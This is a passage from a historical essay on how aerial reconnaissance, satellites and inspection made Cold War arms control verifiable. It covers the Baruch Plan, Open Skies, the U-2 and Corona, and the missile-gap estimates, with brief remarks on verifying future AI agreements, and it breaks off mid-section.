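# How reconnaissance satellites and on-site inspection made Cold War arms control verifiable, and what AI agreements would need

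## What verification is, and why the Cold War rivals lacked it

Arms control is usually defined as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave this definition in 1961, and Vaynman still uses it in *Enemies in Agreement*. Verification means finding out whether the other side is keeping its word. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no way to do this. By 1991 each side's satellites routinely photographed the other's missile fields, its inspectors lived beside the other's missile plants, and the two countries had signed five agreements limiting their nuclear forces.

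Scholars of the period disagree about how much the new means of checking had to do with the agreements. Some hold that governments could sign limits only once they could see whether the rival kept them. Podvig and Woolf (2019) argue in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that some of the treaties did little more than ratify forces that both sides would probably have chosen anyway, and that the deep cuts of 1987 and 1991 followed a thaw in relations rather than causing one. Panda (2026) points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that proposals to pace the development of advanced AI also face the problem of verification, because somebody has to know whether rival states and firms are honouring the deal.

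### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Suppose that in 1973 an American satellite photographs a new excavation in a Soviet missile field. Taking the photograph is monitoring, which means collecting information about what another state is doing, whether or not a treaty exists. Analysts in Washington then conclude that the hole is a silo for a new long-range missile. They also conclude that it breaks SALT I, the first product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which both sides had promised in 1972 to start no more such silos. Verification is this judgement about compliance, which means whether the Soviet Union is in fact keeping its promise. If it appears not to be, political leaders have to decide how to respond. They can ask for an explanation, demand that the Soviet side fill in the hole, leave the treaty or let the matter pass. A sharper camera improves the photograph, but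 it can't clarify a vaguely worded treaty or settle whether one silo is worth a crisis.

As Podvig and Woolf describe the US-Soviet treaties, each government did its own analysis, judged for itself whether the other was complying, and took its complaints to a joint commission, where the two delegations could exchange explanations or work out a solution. Neither government handed its data to an independent body with the power to rule on disputes.

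Pictures could show a suspect site clearly and still leave years of argument about what it meant and what to do about it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of the 1972 package, allowed both sides to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outward, so that nobody could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the edge. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar mattered militarily, since it was unsuited to guiding interceptors. The Reagan administration pressed the case anyway, and made it public shortly after announcing a missile defence programme of its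 own that was incompatible with the same treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

The nuclear inspections in news about Iran or North Korea differ from the checks that armed rivals make on each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how agency staff use inspections, samples, seals and cameras to check each state's declarations. The aim is to notice in time if a state diverts enough material to make a weapon. Armed rivals have no standing inspectorate or standard procedure, so they must agree on their own, and both sides still have weapons and secrets to keep.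 Panda rightly complains that writers on AI blur the two systems. A state that has renounced a weapon can give inspectors access that a state still relying on it cannot.

### What there was to count

The warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. In the 1950s, warheads were carried mostly by bombers, which took hours to reach their targets. Missiles cut that time to minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km, enough to travel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Medium-range missiles fly roughly 1,000 to 3,000 km. From Soviet soil they could hit Western Europe but not the United States, and American ones could reach Soviet cities only from bases in allied countries. Submarines also carried missiles.

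The launcher is the silo, tube or vehicle that holds the missile and from which a crew fires it. The distinction between launcher and warhead matters a good deal in arms control, because a silo is large and fixed in place, while a warhead is small enough to fit in a van. Also, once engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs), a state could multiply its warheads without digging new silos.

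### Why hidden arming feeds on itself

Two rival governments can end up in an arms race even if neither intends to attack. Each would gladly save the money and face fewer missiles, provided the other also holds back. But each can build in secret. As Vaynman describes, a state that wrongly expects restraint from its rival, and so fails to match a hidden build-up, may end up worse off than if it had paid for the weapons. So it builds as insurance. The rival notices or suspects the build-up, cannot tell whether it is insurance or preparation for an attack, and builds too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes the other less safe, and the other responds in kind.

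Even slight suspicion can lead a government to arm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 1, arming at 0, and holding back while its rival secretly arms at −10. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating, restraint is the better choice only when (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 10, which means when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A government that is 85 per cent sure of its rival's good faith would still arm. Monitoring can lower *p* by providing reassuring evidence, and it can reduce the loss from being cheated by revealing the cheating early enough for the government to catch up.

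All this assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint. A government that wants superiority faces no dilemma, and evidence of its rival's restraint will not stop it from building. That may partly explain why formal agreements are uncommon even though arms races are so expensive. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states over the same period. The stakes also matter. Panda observes that the worse the possible outcome, the harder governments find it to leave the worst case out of their planning, and that fear of a Soviet first strike never quite left American strategy.

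### An open society and a closed one

The United States was more open about its weapons than the Soviet Union was. A Soviet official who wanted to know what weapons the United States was buying could read newspapers and transcripts of congressional hearings. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that Moscow could check American compliance by following public debate, while Washington had no equivalent source. Heritage was arguing for tougher treaty terms and had good reason to play up the contrast, but the record of Soviet practice mostly supports its claim. Harrison's *Secrecy*, a study of the Soviet defence industry, describes secrecy so thorough that officials became adept at hiding things from one another.

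The Soviet government also falsified its figures. An article from the Hoover Institution cites the historian R. W. Davies's finding that Stalin's Politburo decided to lie about military spending while Soviet diplomats took part in the League of Nations disarmament talks of the early 1930s. By 1932, two-thirds of defence spending was recorded under civilian headings. Half a century later, nuclear arms negotiators still could not take the government's published figures at face value.

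Soviet secrecy had some military justification. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in 1955 the United States already had the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked a good list of where they were. Target intelligence was so poor through the 1950s that planners fell back on guesswork. Secrecy therefore helped protect the weaker side, since a photograph of an airfield taken for arms control could also help bombers hit it. Soviet negotiators held that checking on arms without first abolishing them was licensed espionage, and they saw President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, under which each side would have photographed the other from the air, as an example.

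The Americans replied that a promise to disarm is empty without some way of checking it. SIPRI treats both sides' convictions as sincere, and the two sides argued for decades over whether disarmament or verification should come first. In the late 1950s the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the Americans to hunters arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods, because they wanted to settle verification before agreeing to disarm.

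The negotiating record shows the same tilt. In one compilation, 20 of 22 American verification proposals involved some form of intrusive monitoring, compared with six of nine Soviet ones. But both governments put forward schemes that they knew the other would refuse, so the numbers reflect posturing as well as real preferences. The United States, though the more open society, also had sites it did not want inspected. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists running around their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels touring its secret workshops.

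### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons broke down over these points. In January 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Its staff would be free to enter and leave any country. States that cheated would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

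The United States would give up its own bombs in stages, once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a survey of Soviet resources came first, before any comparable American concession, so the United States could have called off the process partway through, after learning a great deal and giving up very little.

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and committees would work out the controls. The Security Council veto would remain. In July he told the commission that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Wu (1972) traces how the Soviet position then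 changed in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. Soviet delegates came to accept periodic visits to declared plants, but they refused to let inspectors live in the country. They offered almost nothing on undeclared plants, which the commission had identified as the most troublesome part of the problem. At the end of December, ten members voted for a report built on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

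Wu reports one historian's suggestion that fear of inspection played a large part in killing the Baruch Plan, because foreigners with authority inside the Soviet Union could have found strengths to attack and weaknesses to exploit. She adds that nobody can prove or disprove it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents documents from Stalin's files that make it harder to blame the failure on inspection alone. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject checking altogether. Within a month Stalin had approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The deadlock continued despite this change in the Soviet wording on inspection. Gromyko said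 forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, which seems right. The Soviet fear of exposure was probably real and certainly convenient, and nothing in the episode suggests that better instruments would have saved the plan. The commission's own scientists had reported in October 1946 that they saw no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. But every method under consideration, including aerial surveys, required the Soviet government to agree first to let foreigners enter or fly over its territory.

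Over the following decades, states became able to do some checks without that agreement. They could use their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which diplomats came to call national technical means, to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. Two further methods still needed consent and became widely used only in the 1980s. In data exchange, each side formally declares how many treaty-limited items it has and where they are. In on-site inspection, one side visits the other's facilities, or keeps a permanent presence there, under agreed rules. The table lists treaties by year of signature and largely follows Mayhew and colleagues for the means of checking.

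| Year | Event | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Open Skies proposal (never took effect) | Flights over each other's territory by consent, with an exchange of military blueprints |
| 1960 | First American satellite photographs of Soviet territory | Photography from orbit, with no treaty and no consent |
| 1963 | Partial test ban, covering nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means, including sensors for radioactive debris |
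| 1972 | SALT I (ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on missile launchers) | National technical means |
| 1979 | SALT II (never entered into force) | National technical means |
| 1987 | INF Treaty, eliminating ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange and on-site inspection |
| 1991 | START I, cutting long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection and continuous monitoring at missile plants |

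## Open Skies: observation by consent

An American aircraft photographing a Soviet airfield with the Soviet government's permission could bring home the same picture as a spy plane, but nobody would shoot at it and the Soviets would know what it had seen. Such observation by consent differs from treaty verification because it can take place even when neither side has made a promise that needs checking. Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, for example, would have let each side count the other's bombers, but it set no limit on bombers or any other weapon.

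### The offer at Geneva

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva. On 21 July Eisenhower addressed the Soviet delegates directly and proposed that their two countries immediately exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and give each other facilities for photographing their territory from the air. The proposal did not include weapon designs, as Eisenhower confirmed to his advisers a week later.

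The aim was to prevent surprise attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's reasoning on 28 July that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping nuclear retaliation. In 1955 that required destroying the other side's bombers on the ground. If regular photography exposed preparations for an attack, the intended victim could get its bombers into the air, and the attack would no longer make sense.

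Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) called aerial photographs essential but insufficient, because the scheme also needed a full inventory of weapons at the outset and people or instruments watching each base. A later paper in the State Department's published records said Open Skies could give timely warning of an attack by conventional ground or sea forces, much less than Dulles had claimed. Senator William Knowland worried that hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance might drop nuclear bombs all at once. Dulles answered that the scheme needed only a few aircraft.

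*Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* notes that American diplomats had been suggesting aerial inspection to Moscow since 1945, always as a way of checking bans and reductions. The United States first offered it by itself in 1955. Historians usually credit Open Skies to a panel that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the President, convened at the Quantico marine base in Virginia that June, with the economist Walt Rostow in the chair. Rockefeller's part in the preparations annoyed Dulles, who recorded in a note of 12 July that he had told Rockefeller the President should not be getting this kind of advice from outside the State Department (Dulles 1955, *Memorandum of a Conversation*). Eight days later, Dulles cabled Washington in support of the flights.

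### The Soviet refusal

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said his government would study the plan. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, rejected it at the buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took the notes and described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955).

Khrushchev objected that the plan would leave every weapon in place and even allowed for more, while the way to reduce tension was to reduce arms. He also said that the flights would merely let the intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would surely have paid a great many roubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower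 replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. His example probably helped the Soviet case more than his own, since photographs taken in peacetime would still be useful on the first day of a war.

By the following winter, Soviet officials were saying outright that the scheme would identify targets for the American air force. American analysts came to take this concern seriously. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a top secret 1963 paper, prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that named military vulnerability as the main Soviet objection to inspections.

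The exchange was also lopsided, and both governments knew it. On 20 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955), Eisenhower said he did not think the United States would lose anything by mutual overflights, since the Russians already knew where American installations were. An official American report on the bomb project had printed a plan he called "a perfect bomber's map" of Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* estimated that anyone with a hired private plane could photograph 99 per cent of American territory, while American reconnaissance aircraft could not get far past the Soviet frontier without being shot at. The United States was therefore mostly offering Moscow information it already had in return for information Washington lacked. Dulles reported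 the same day, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, that the military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviets.

The balance was less clear for other kinds of access. In a 1951 estimate, also cited in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the CIA judged that detailed inspection of atomic research would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily". That kind of inspection would have opened laboratories where the Americans did have secrets, whereas the Soviet Union had more to lose from aerial observation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives a formal theory of how such exposure can prevent an agreement even when the exposed side intends to keep it.

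Bulganin's public answer, on 4 August, was milder. He said that both countries were so vast that anyone could hide anything in them, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. The United States met the second objection by offering to include overseas bases. The first is compatible with the complaint about targets, because a camera that misses a camouflaged missile can still fix the position of a runway. The Soviet Union could have revealed its airfields and still been unable to prove that it was hiding nothing else. Jules Moch, the French delegate to the United Nations disarmament talks, conceded in 1956 that aerial photographs would not detect properly camouflaged rocket sites.

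### Did Eisenhower want a yes?

The day after the proposal, Khrushchev told a group that included President Eisenhower that people at conferences always made offers they knew others would reject, purely for propaganda. Eisenhower informed the National Security Council that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

Good evidence supports Khrushchev's suspicion. At breakfast on 20 July, Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, had warned that the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb" would make headway in world opinion. Dulles's cable recommended the overflight offer partly because its "spectacular appearance" might take that advantage away. He wanted it to look improvised, so nobody in Washington was to hint that it was planned, though two or three trusted congressional leaders could be told in confidence. That evening the President discussed the idea with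 Dulles, Rockefeller, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others. Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official, recalled in an account reproduced in the State Department's document list for *July 20, 1955* that nobody argued against it. The most serious debate was over whether it should have its own speech.

The Quantico papers took a similar approach. In a government memorandum, *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, Taquey (1955) observed that the papers listed tactical moves for extracting concessions and were not presented as a strategic plan. Earlier, in 1952, Washington had proposed cutting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, believing, according to *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, that the Communists would never agree. When the Soviet government accepted the figure of 1.5 million in May 1955, the Americans shelved their own offer.

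The best evidence on the other side is what Eisenhower said in private. At the breakfast, talking to his own officials and two British ministers, he went further than they asked. When Dulles wondered whether overflights would cause difficulties during war games, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch. Back in Washington, he told the Council he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which would have put observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields, if Khrushchev accepted the flights. He suggested pressing on even if that meant adopting some of the Soviet proposals. He repeated the offer to accept Soviet ground teams in a letter to Bulganin that October, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology that ICAAD has put online.

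There are two other accounts of his motives. *Open Skies*, a study written when the idea was revived decades later, describes the offer as a test of how serious Moscow was about disarmament, in which case a refusal would have been informative too. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, sees the offer as an attempt to give legal cover to the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the CIA was then finishing. The Geneva memoranda do not mention the plane, but few people knew of it, so the omission is weak evidence against this account.

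Eisenhower would probably have honoured the Open Skies offer if the Soviets had accepted it, which is compatible with Dulles seeing a refusal as useful. Since the Americans expected to learn more than they gave away, the offer would have looked much the same whether it was sincere or tactical.

Open Skies soon lost its value as propaganda. Britain and France had to show voters progress towards fewer weapons, but the American delegation would talk of little except photography. In December 1955 the United Nations endorsed Open Skies but also asked for feasible disarmament measures. By the summer of 1956 the Americans had stopped insisting that flights come first and were hinting at a trial over a token area. By then Gromyko, again speaking for the Soviet Union, was calling the flights "notorious".

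### Flying without permission

Meanwhile, the Americans had begun taking photographs anyway. Early in 1956 the US Air Force sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union in a project called Genetrix. Muszyński-Sulima reports that the Americans recovered 54 of the 516 balloons, and that only 34 yielded useful pictures. At dusk the balloons sank low enough for Soviet fighters to reach them, and the wind carried many away from anything worth photographing.

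The U-2 did better because a pilot could steer it. It cruised at about 21 km, above the reach of Soviet fighters and, at first, of Soviet missiles. On 4 July 1956 one photographed the Leningrad area. Soviet radar tracked it and Moscow protested within a week, so the programme was secret mainly from the American public. Over the next four years U-2s made about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union, concentrating on bomber bases, nuclear plants and the missile test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The photographs calmed fears about Soviet bombers and narrowed the argument over Soviet missiles without settling it.

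On 1 May 1960, a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The US government said that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then announced that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower ended the flights over Soviet territory.

For four years, then, the Americans had photographed the Soviet Union even though it had refused permission. With consent, they could have flown regularly over the whole country instead of making occasional dashes, and a failed flight would not have caused a diplomatic crisis. Eisenhower could also have shown people the photographs, which was hard to do when they had been obtained by trespassing.

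### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, when both superpowers had long been able to photograph each other from orbit. The new version also covered their allies. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies on 24 March 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002 and had 34 parties by 2020.

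Annual quotas set how many flights each country could make and how many it had to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) describes how a flight worked. The visiting team gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and then presented a route and altitude. The host could ask for changes because of weather or flight safety, but it could not close off any part of its territory. Host officials flew on the aircraft. The treaty allowed four types of sensor. Its still cameras had a ground resolution of 30 cm, roughly enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. Any party could ask for copies of the pictures from another party's flight.

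These rules made the flights a poor way to catch cheating. Three days' notice is long enough to suspend an exercise or move a vehicle under a roof, and satellite operators give no notice. American and Russian analysts had their own satellites, so they can't have learned much from the flights.

Most of the other parties had no reconnaissance satellites. Without the treaty they depended on whatever Washington or Moscow chose to show them, and neither was disinterested. The flights gave them pictures of known origin, taken with sensors that everyone had agreed on and with the host country's own people aboard. A small state could show Russia such a picture without exposing anyone's secret satellite or asking others to take an ally's word. The same State Department paper that doubted how much warning Open Skies would give had suggested that limited agreements might still build confidence and give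 unfriendly countries some practice with inspection. By 2020 companies were selling satellite images about as sharp as the treaty's, which weakened the case for the flights. But a company can decline to sell, and the host country takes no part in collecting its images.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, note that numerous allies had pressed it to stay. Washington complained that Russia had broken the rules, including by preventing American flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed enclave on the Baltic. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Moscow appeared to be using Open Skies images to support a doctrine of striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided weapons (The Moscow Times, 2021). The Soviet Union had made the same argument against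 Open Skies in 1955. However, Pompeo was defending an unpopular decision, and Russia had satellites that could photograph the same infrastructure.

Russia's exit took effect on 18 December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*). The bill in the Russian parliament cited the fact that the United States could still receive information from the flights, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. After the United States left the treaty, its allies who remained could still photograph Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Europe's other conventional arms agreements were already failing, and The Wilson Quarterly (2021) had called Open Skies the last working pillar of that system. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* lists 32 remaining parties, including Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, none of which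 can now use the treaty to fly over Russia.

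## How satellites ended the missile gap

When the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped in May 1960, American intelligence officers had not found any Soviet ICBMs outside a test range, but they had told their government to expect between 140 and 200 on launchers by mid-1961. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describe it as a comparison between the ICBMs the United States planned to build and the ICBMs its analysts thought the Soviet Union would build. The American figure came from budgets, while the Soviet figure was an estimate based on little evidence. No treaty limited missiles at the time, so closing the gap depended only on monitoring.

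### Counting missiles nobody had seen

Khrushchev himself supplied some of the evidence for a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June a CIA paper was treating this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter.

American monitors could also follow the test flights from the Tyuratam range. The Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers who advised the CIA, correctly judged that the Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds (227 tonnes) and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July, but there had been only 15 by August 1959. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets might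 have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

Test flights showed what the missile could do but gave little indication of how many stood ready to fire, so analysts turned to factory output. In late 1959 they drafted a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. It projected 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. The analysts got the low figures by assuming that one plant was making the missiles and the high figures by assuming two.

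Nobody had found either plant. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) still gave only a likely city, Kuybyshev on the Volga. In its example calculation, a single large factory might reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months, and so produce 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Subtracting those used for tests and space launches would leave 125 to 200 for the armed forces. Each step was plausible, but the analysts admitted that they did not know how many factories there were or how fast they worked. They also thought that building launch sites, rather than producing missiles, had become the bottleneck.

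The search for those sites had found almost nothing. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. It rated four others as possible, including Plesetsk in the north-west, and none as probable.

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, thought the failure to find missiles was evidence against a large Soviet force. From what American contractors told him about their own programme, he estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left plenty of traces. Air Force intelligence officers replied that the U-2s had missed large parts of the country and that the missiles were there. Finding no missiles was evidence that there were none only if the search would probably have found them, and in 1960 nobody could say how likely that was.

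The guesses also tended to suit the agencies that made them. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as serving the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy favoured an estimate of 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA director 400 and the Air Force 700.

Francis Gary Powers's U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 might have shortened the missile gap debate had he not been shot down. His planned route covered Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the Soviets had started building an ICBM complex at Yur'ya the previous autumn. Parkinson and Potter believe his photographs would have revealed launch facilities at both places.

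### How Corona worked

The CIA and the Air Force had been developing a photographic satellite, code-named Corona, since 1958. They launched it under the public name Discoverer and passed it off as a scientific programme. A CIA documentary history (1995) describes how it worked.

A Thor rocket with an Agena second stage took off from Vandenberg, on the Californian coast, and flew south over the ocean into an orbit that passed near both poles. Because the Earth turned underneath, each orbit took the camera over a different strip of territory. The early missions lasted 17 orbits, seven of which crossed countries that American aircraft could not enter. Crews launched in the early afternoon so that it would be daylight when the satellite passed over its targets and when the film came down. They also had to time each launch between trains, because a busy railway line ran through the base and the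 payload was secret.

The Air Force had earlier hoped to transmit satellite pictures by radio, but Corona's designers decided to bring the film itself back because it would show more detail. The exposed film wound into a capsule at the front of the satellite. As the satellite passed over Alaska at the end of the mission, the Agena tilted downwards and released the capsule. Small rockets set the capsule spinning to keep it steady, a larger one slowed it enough to fall out of orbit, and then another set slowed the spin. After shedding its heat shield, the capsule opened a parachute near Hawaii. An aircraft flew over the parachute, caught it with a hook slung beneath the plane and winched the capsule aboard. Releasing the capsule one second early or late moved the landing point by about five miles (8 km).

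Between February 1959 and June 1960 the team attempted a dozen launches, eight of them with cameras, and recovered no film. One capsule came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. Another went into a higher orbit because its braking rocket fired in the wrong direction. The film kept tearing in the vacuum until Eastman Kodak replaced its acetate base with polyester.

On 18 August 1960 the team launched Discoverer XIV with a camera and 20 pounds of film, and the next day an aircraft caught its film capsule. The film covered about a million square miles (2.6 million square kilometres) of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, including more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. It was still unclear whether the Soviet government would tolerate satellites overhead.

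The pictures were much coarser than the U-2's. Their ground resolution was about 40 feet (12 metres), enough to find an airfield or a big construction site but not to make out the equipment there. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites. They found no ICBMs, so the most celebrated Corona mission did not settle whether there was a missile gap. A second successful mission, in December, covered Plesetsk, but interpreters could not be certain of the site's purpose from the pictures. Only 12 of the first 30 missions, up to the end of 1962, were productive. Resolution improved to about 10 feet by 1963.

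### Tests, an explosion and a spy

Meanwhile, other sources were gradually weakening the case for the high estimates. During test flights, missiles radio performance data, called telemetry, to their engineers, and foreign listening posts can record it too. The Hyland panel heard briefings on telemetry in 1959. In January 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles would not tell senators how the agency learned about failed launches, because the sources were too sensitive. Censors cut many passages on test-data collection from the published estimates, so it is hard to say how much telemetry contributed. It could help establish what kind of missile the Soviets were testing and whether it worked, but not how many they had deployed.

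On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts later worked out that an unusual number of aircraft had flown into the Tyuratam test range from that day on, and that the range had then gone quiet for three months. Agents eventually reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. The analysts concluded that a new type of ICBM had blown up on its first test. Until then, forecasters had all assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 was reliable, but it was enormous, had to be moved by rail and could not hold its propellants for long. If a more practical missile was on the way, the Soviets had good reason to build few SS-6s and wait.

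Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. Over the next two years he supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, over 90 per cent of them on military subjects. He first met his case officers in April 1961. The CIA's report on their meetings, dated 16 May, described the missile gap as a hoax. According to the report, Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a tremendous ICBM force when he had practically none. Penkovsky added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served that purpose.

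Penkovsky had answered the question directly and correctly. But he was a single source repeating what others had told him, and he might have been mistaken or planted. The estimate of 7 June 1961 mentioned similar information from a clandestine source only in a footnote, and its main text still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

The agencies disagreed in June, although they had the same evidence. The State Department's intelligence chief put the number between 75 and 125 and wanted the estimate to include a maximum, which he put at 200. He argued that policymakers needed to know the worst case the evidence allowed. Air Force intelligence said at least 120. Army and Navy intelligence said "a few", reasoning that a missile twice the size of the American Atlas and dependent on railways needed construction work too big to miss. They reached the right answer before the decisive photographs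 arrived. But they also had an interest in a low number, and nobody could yet show that their confidence in the search was better founded than the Air Force's doubts.

### Recognising a launch site

Better Corona film arrived that summer. Within three months, interpreters had positively identified ICBM complexes under construction at Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, north-east of Moscow, and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. They listed Kostroma as a possible fourth. Nobody had previously suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma. Plesetsk remained a suspected complex because the photographs could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

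The interpreters knew what to look for because they had seen the pattern at Tyuratam, where the Soviets tried out their launch pads before building them in the field. Launch areas A and B at the test range were massive, with railway lines running up to the pad. Area C, begun in 1959, was simpler, with a pair of pads that missiles reached by road. The new complexes had paired, road-served pads like those at Area C. At Yur'ya the interpreters counted eight pads in four pairs, each pair three or four nautical miles from the next.

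The match also helped analysts estimate when the sites would be ready. The dimensions of Area C and the equipment there suggested a smaller missile than the SS-6. The Soviets were test-flying new types of missile, but about half of the 26 launches of these types up to mid-September 1961 had failed. Analysts did not expect a new ICBM to be ready until the second half of 1962. Even Yur'ya, the most advanced of the confirmed complexes, was unfinished. The photographs therefore showed a force still being built, and the Soviets probably could not yet launch missiles from those sites.

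On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, reproduced in the State Department's historical series as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States and expected no marked increase for some months. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk, and the high figure for a few more complexes that the cameras had missed.

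The photographs explain only part of the fall in the estimate from 140–200 to 10–25. The majority had already lowered its figure to 50–100 in June, based on the test record, the fruitless search for missile complexes and other fragments of evidence. From the summer's film, analysts learned what a complex looked like and roughly how much of the country they had checked.

### What five sightings could prove

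In September the agencies claimed good intelligence coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely, and they had identified five confirmed or possible complexes. A simple calculation that is not in the estimate shows how much these two facts could establish together.

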